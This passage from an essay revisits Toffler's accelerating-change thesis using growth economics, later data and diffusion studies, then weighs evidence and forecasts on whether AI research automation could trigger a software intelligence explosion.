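Part of this disagreement comes from the different units. Fort and colleagues count new patents per research dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose φ is 0.5 and knowledge quadruples. Each researcher then makes twice as many discoveries but adds half as much in percentage terms, so both results can be right. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the new findings are strong evidence against a φ of −2, but they don't show that φ is above 1. The total stock of American patents grew at a rising rate, but research spending tripled over the same period, so feedback may not have been the cause.

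If ideas are still plentiful, the weak point may be the step from application to diffusion. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which less productive firms keep their customers and lagging firms fail to catch up with the leaders. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) offers another explanation, based on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The returns to research rose sharply, but innovations also seem to have gone out of date sooner because rivals overtook them. This would explain much of what Toffler's readers recognised in their own lives, since products can replace each other faster and faster without the economy growing any faster.

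### More combinations than anyone can test

Toffler's argument from combinations faces a related difficulty. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) accepts that people make new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. But he concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn many possible ideas into usable ones.

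Thirty techniques allow about a billion combinations, so if researchers can test a million a year, they need more than a thousand years to test them all. A thirty-first technique doubles the number of combinations but doesn't change how many researchers can test the next year. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones likewise treats the supply of untested combinations as practically endless, which leaves the speed of testing as the constraint.

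Even if researchers tested every combination, progress would grow more slowly than the number of combinations, because good ones are rare. Suppose the values of combinations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The best combination available from ten techniques would then be worth about 7.5, and the best from thirty about 21. Researchers would have to test about a million times as many combinations to find one less than three times as good. The gain would be larger if extreme successes were more common, and nobody knows how common they are. Either way, anything that makes testing easier, including AI that does research, matters more than adding another technique.

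### Toffler's trends since 1970

Toffler's series end in the 1960s, and more than fifty years of later data now exist for them.

| What Toffler counts | His figure | What happened afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rich countries | 4.5–5.0% a year in 1960–1968 | About 2% a year in the 2010s, slightly less in 2023 and 2024 | Slower growth |
| World urban population | 6.5% a year, doubling in 11 years | About 2.3% a year since 1970; took almost 30 years to double | Slower growth |
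| Top speed of human travel | 18,000 mph | 24,791 mph in 1969, with no appreciable gain since | Stopped |
| World energy use | 10 Q a century | About 60 Q a century | Still growing, at a lower percentage rate |
| Scientific articles | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling about every 14 years | Roughly constant percentage rate |
| Chemical elements | One every 3 years after 1900 | Thirteen since 1970, none since 2010 | Slower |

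The economic series matters most, because Toffler said outright that doubling times were shrinking. At 5 percent a year output doubles in about 14 years, and at 2 percent it takes 35. Slower population growth explains part of the decline, but output per person also slowed. In the United States it grew by 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.74 percent from 1970 to 1994, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002). It had grown by 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, so Toffler was writing at the end of a period of unusually fast growth. His figure for cities was probably wrong even then, since United Nations estimates put urban growth in the 1960s at just under 3 percent.

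The human speed record looks like the strongest evidence against Toffler. The crew of Apollo 10 set it in May 1969, on the way home from the Moon, more than a year before *Future Shock* came out. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s, although Concorde flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003.

Toffler took his energy figures from the physicist Homi Bhabha, who in 1955 used Q for the energy in 33,000 million tons of coal, about 1,000 exajoules. Ten Q a century is therefore 100 exajoules a year, and the Energy Institute's statistics now put world use at around 600. On Bhabha's numbers, energy use grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1850 to 1955, and since then growth has averaged 2.6 percent. The higher average comes from the years before the 1973 oil crisis, when use grew by nearly 5 percent a year. Since the crisis it has grown by less than 2 percent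 a year.

Science kept up its pace for longer than the historian of science Derek de Solla Price expected. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he argued that the number of scientists could not go on growing so much faster than the population, because another hundredfold increase would leave more scientists than people. He forecast an S-curve and suspected that science had passed its midpoint, where it would be at half its ceiling, in the 1940s or 1950s. Yet Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, in *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021), found that publications had grown by about 5 percent a year since the early 1950s, or roughly thirtyfold by 2020. Price was right that there must be a ceiling, but he put it much too low for papers. The result supports Toffler's claim that recorded science would keep growing exponentially. It does not support a rising percentage rate, and more papers need not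 mean proportionally more knowledge.

### Whether technologies still spread faster

Toffler's case is stronger on diffusion, though not because of Young's data on household appliances. Recent appliances could enter Young's sample only if they had peaked quickly, which can make their average time to peak look much too short. Suppose appliances have always taken between 5 and 45 years to peak, with every length equally likely, so the true average is 25. If appliances were launched evenly over 1939–1959, a researcher in 1970 who counted only those that had already peaked would get an average of about 14 years, even though nothing had sped up. Young's figure of 8 years is lower still, but the real change was probably much smaller than the drop from 34 suggests.

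*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, uses a far longer record. It estimates how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach each of up to 166 countries after their invention. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags than older ones. The data end in 2003, so the same bias affects the newest technologies, such as the internet, which was too recent to show a 45-year lag. But most of the technologies date from before 1950, which gave even slow countries at least half a century to adopt them. The study is better evidence for Toffler than anything he had in 1970.

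However, a technology still has to spread within a country after it arrives. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the lag between a technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones had shrunk, but the gap in how intensively people used it had widened. Toffler's cycle depends on widespread use, so a country that gets its first computers early but has few of them contributes little to it.

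## Whether AI that does research speeds up the cycle

The loop that Jones describes between ideas and population weakened once richer families had fewer children. AI that does research could restore the loop and make it much faster, since a human researcher takes decades to raise and train but a company can copy a program in minutes. If engineers make the program twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

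### When knowledge supplies the researchers

Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to knowledge, so that *L* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Jones's equation then becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ·*c*^λ·*A*^(λ + φ)

and the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ + φ − 1). Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. With constant research effort, φ alone had to exceed 1. If AI supplies the effort, a φ of 0.5 is enough as long as λ is above 0.5.

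With λ at 1, computer chips, whose φ was about 0.8, would be well above the lower threshold, but crops would still be far below it. Better seeds also can't be used to do research, so farming would have to get its extra research effort from AI developed elsewhere.

How far the total exceeds 1 also matters. In an example from Kendiukhov, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months while people design it. After ten years it matches its engineers and takes over their work. The exponent is then 2, and the formula gives an infinite level of AI just over two years later. With an exponent of 1.1, that takes about 22 years. Kendiukhov adds that machines would probably start helping before they matched their engineers, so growth should already be above its exponential trend by then.

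### What could hold the loop back

Researchers also need computers to run experiments, and better software does not increase the number of chips. Suppose effort equals *L*^a·*C*^(1 − a), where *C* is computing power and *a* measures how much effort depends on researchers. If AI makes *L* grow with knowledge but *C* stays fixed, growth accelerates only if *a*λ + φ is above 1. In the table, λ is 1 and φ is 0.5.

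| Weight on researchers, *a* | *a*λ + φ | Growth rate after knowledge doubles, relative to the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 141% |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0.83 | 89% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 71% |

Slow experiments, like scarce chips, limit how much AI can speed up research. If a training run takes three months, a laboratory can learn from at most four successive runs a year, however many researchers study the results. Tasks that still need people also limit the speedup. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only ten times faster.

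AI can be important even below the threshold. Suppose that φ is 0.5, knowledge grows by 2 percent a year, and AI multiplies research effort by ten once. Growth jumps to 20 percent, then slowly fades, returning to 2 percent after 90 years. By then knowledge has grown a hundredfold, compared with 3.6-fold without AI. In the first few years, people could easily mistake this for an intelligence explosion.

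### A software intelligence explosion

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that AI able to do all AI research could improve its own algorithms and data fast enough to cause a "software intelligence explosion". Their argument is the same as Good's, except that it doesn't require new hardware. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate the explosion's size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025).

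Their model depends mainly on four quantities: how much software progress speeds up when the automated researchers start work, how much software improves with more research, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They call the second quantity *r*, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. In Jones's terms, *r* is λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 whenever φ is below 1 and λ + φ is above 1.

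In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Davidson gives about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. He calls these guesses. A year of progress here means what chips and software together have recently produced in a year, but software alone would have to produce it in the explosion. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. On that estimate, software would have to improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years of progress in one.

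The same post uses this split to answer the objection about scarce chips. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stood still, AI as a whole would still improve five times as fast. Progress could therefore continue without new chips, but this assumes the tenfold speedup in algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips.

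### Signs of a speed-up

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further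 acceleration.

This is the kind of early departure from trend that Kendiukhov described, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz reports the doubling as progress on the ECI, an index of AI capabilities. The index has no natural unit, so it can't show whether ability grows by equal amounts or equal percentages. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. One doubling of pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain that will fade. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the speed-up keeps growing.

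The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI that does research will speed up the cycle. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. The same conversion turns the lower estimate of 1.4 into only 1.3. They point out that speeding up all progress by 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If researchers had a weight of one half, as in the second row of the table above, they would have to supply nearly three times as much work to speed up progress that much.

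All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Davidson's toy model, one of their methods, gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only explosion happens.

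| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

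These methods agree fairly well but are less independent than they look, because several start from evidence about one company. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed its dates only slightly, and even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a large surprise is a good reason to revise the model, but also to wonder whether the measurement is too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they raised that figure to 75 percent in July.

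### Mathematics and the problem of counting results

Mathematics has sped up more clearly than any other field. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025. By December 2026, AI alone or people with heavy AI help had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and djbinder knows of no precedent for this in the history of science. The problems included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November.

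The cost of such work has also fallen sharply. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly one in eleven, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. This bears directly on Weitzman's limit, the number of possible ideas that people can test. Mathematicians can let a program try thousands of problems because a computer can check many of the proofs, but nobody can check a new drug or management method that way.

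OpenAI's results do not yet complete Toffler's cycle, in which the spread of one idea helps people find the next. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for them. He has no doubt that mathematicians would find uses if they understood the new ideas, but they would first have to read and absorb 372 papers. AI could do this instead of mathematicians, which would remove the delay.

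Counting results, like Toffler's counting of books, gives each one the same weight even though some add far more knowledge than others. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI regards 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved only in special cases, while at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Solved problems are still a better measure than papers, because mathematicians had posed the problems before AI could solve them. But they cover only questions people had already asked, and some of the most valuable research finds new ones.

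### Why the speed-up is uneven

AI does much worse when nobody can easily check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use easily verified tasks, and much of METR's evidence comes from such tasks too.

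The gap matters for the loop because choosing a good question and noticing an important result are part of research. If AI can't do them, people will still limit how fast research goes, however quickly AI writes code. But tests like these soon go out of date, and a model that can't yet write an acceptable paper may still save researchers a lot of time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

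Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in human research staff to slow, which would slow progress before counting any help from AI. Compute would still grow, so the earlier assumption of a fixed *C* is too pessimistic. But if software has to make up for slower growth in hardware, some of its gains will only keep progress at its old pace.

### A loop inside the laboratory

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to improve quickly. But Toffler's cycle runs through society, and they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to keep limiting AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress does. AI may find new drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They treat such delays as problems to work on, and want to know whether computer simulations or regulatory reform could safely shorten the trials.

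Current adoption figures fit this view. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16 percent of American employees use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37 percent.

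But a laboratory doesn't have to wait for the other three quarters of businesses to adopt AI. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the bottlenecks that slow AI research from those that slow the automation of the economy. Factories and regulations may delay a robot for years without delaying a better training method, which a company can use the day its researchers find it. METR's findings support this distinction, since research at Anthropic seems to have sped up while most businesses were not using AI.

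The laboratory still depends partly on society, however, because it buys chips with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers, much as spending on computers drives growth in Kurzweil's equations. If adoption stalled for long enough, the money for chips would run short. An explosion could finish before then if it took a year on existing chips, but not if it needed several new generations of them. Even a very fast explosion would not speed up most of Toffler's cycle, because new drugs, power stations and aircraft need testing and building outside the laboratory.

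### Shocks that arrive too fast to absorb

If discovery speeds up and institutions don't, the gap between them widens. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that this has been happening for decades. They think destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building. Each new technology therefore causes a shock, a period in which people don't yet know how to handle its harmful uses. Laws, cultural norms and other institutions normally end this period, but Gabe and Shimi believe society can no longer do so consistently.

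Much of this repeats Toffler, who also feared that change would outpace people's ability to adapt and wanted institutions to screen new technologies. But his future shock comes from the amount of change, so enough harmless novelties could cause it. Gabe and Shimi worry about particular harms, such as obesity from engineered junk food, and attribute the failure to institutions more than to overloaded individuals. Their version is easier to test, because researchers can measure how long a harm lasts before a law or custom reduces it.

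Their claim that society has "lost" an ability suggests that institutions have become worse, but faster change alone could produce the same result. Suppose institutions take ten years to deal with a disruptive technology. If one arrives every twenty years, they are caught up half the time, but if one arrives every five years, they are always dealing with two at once.
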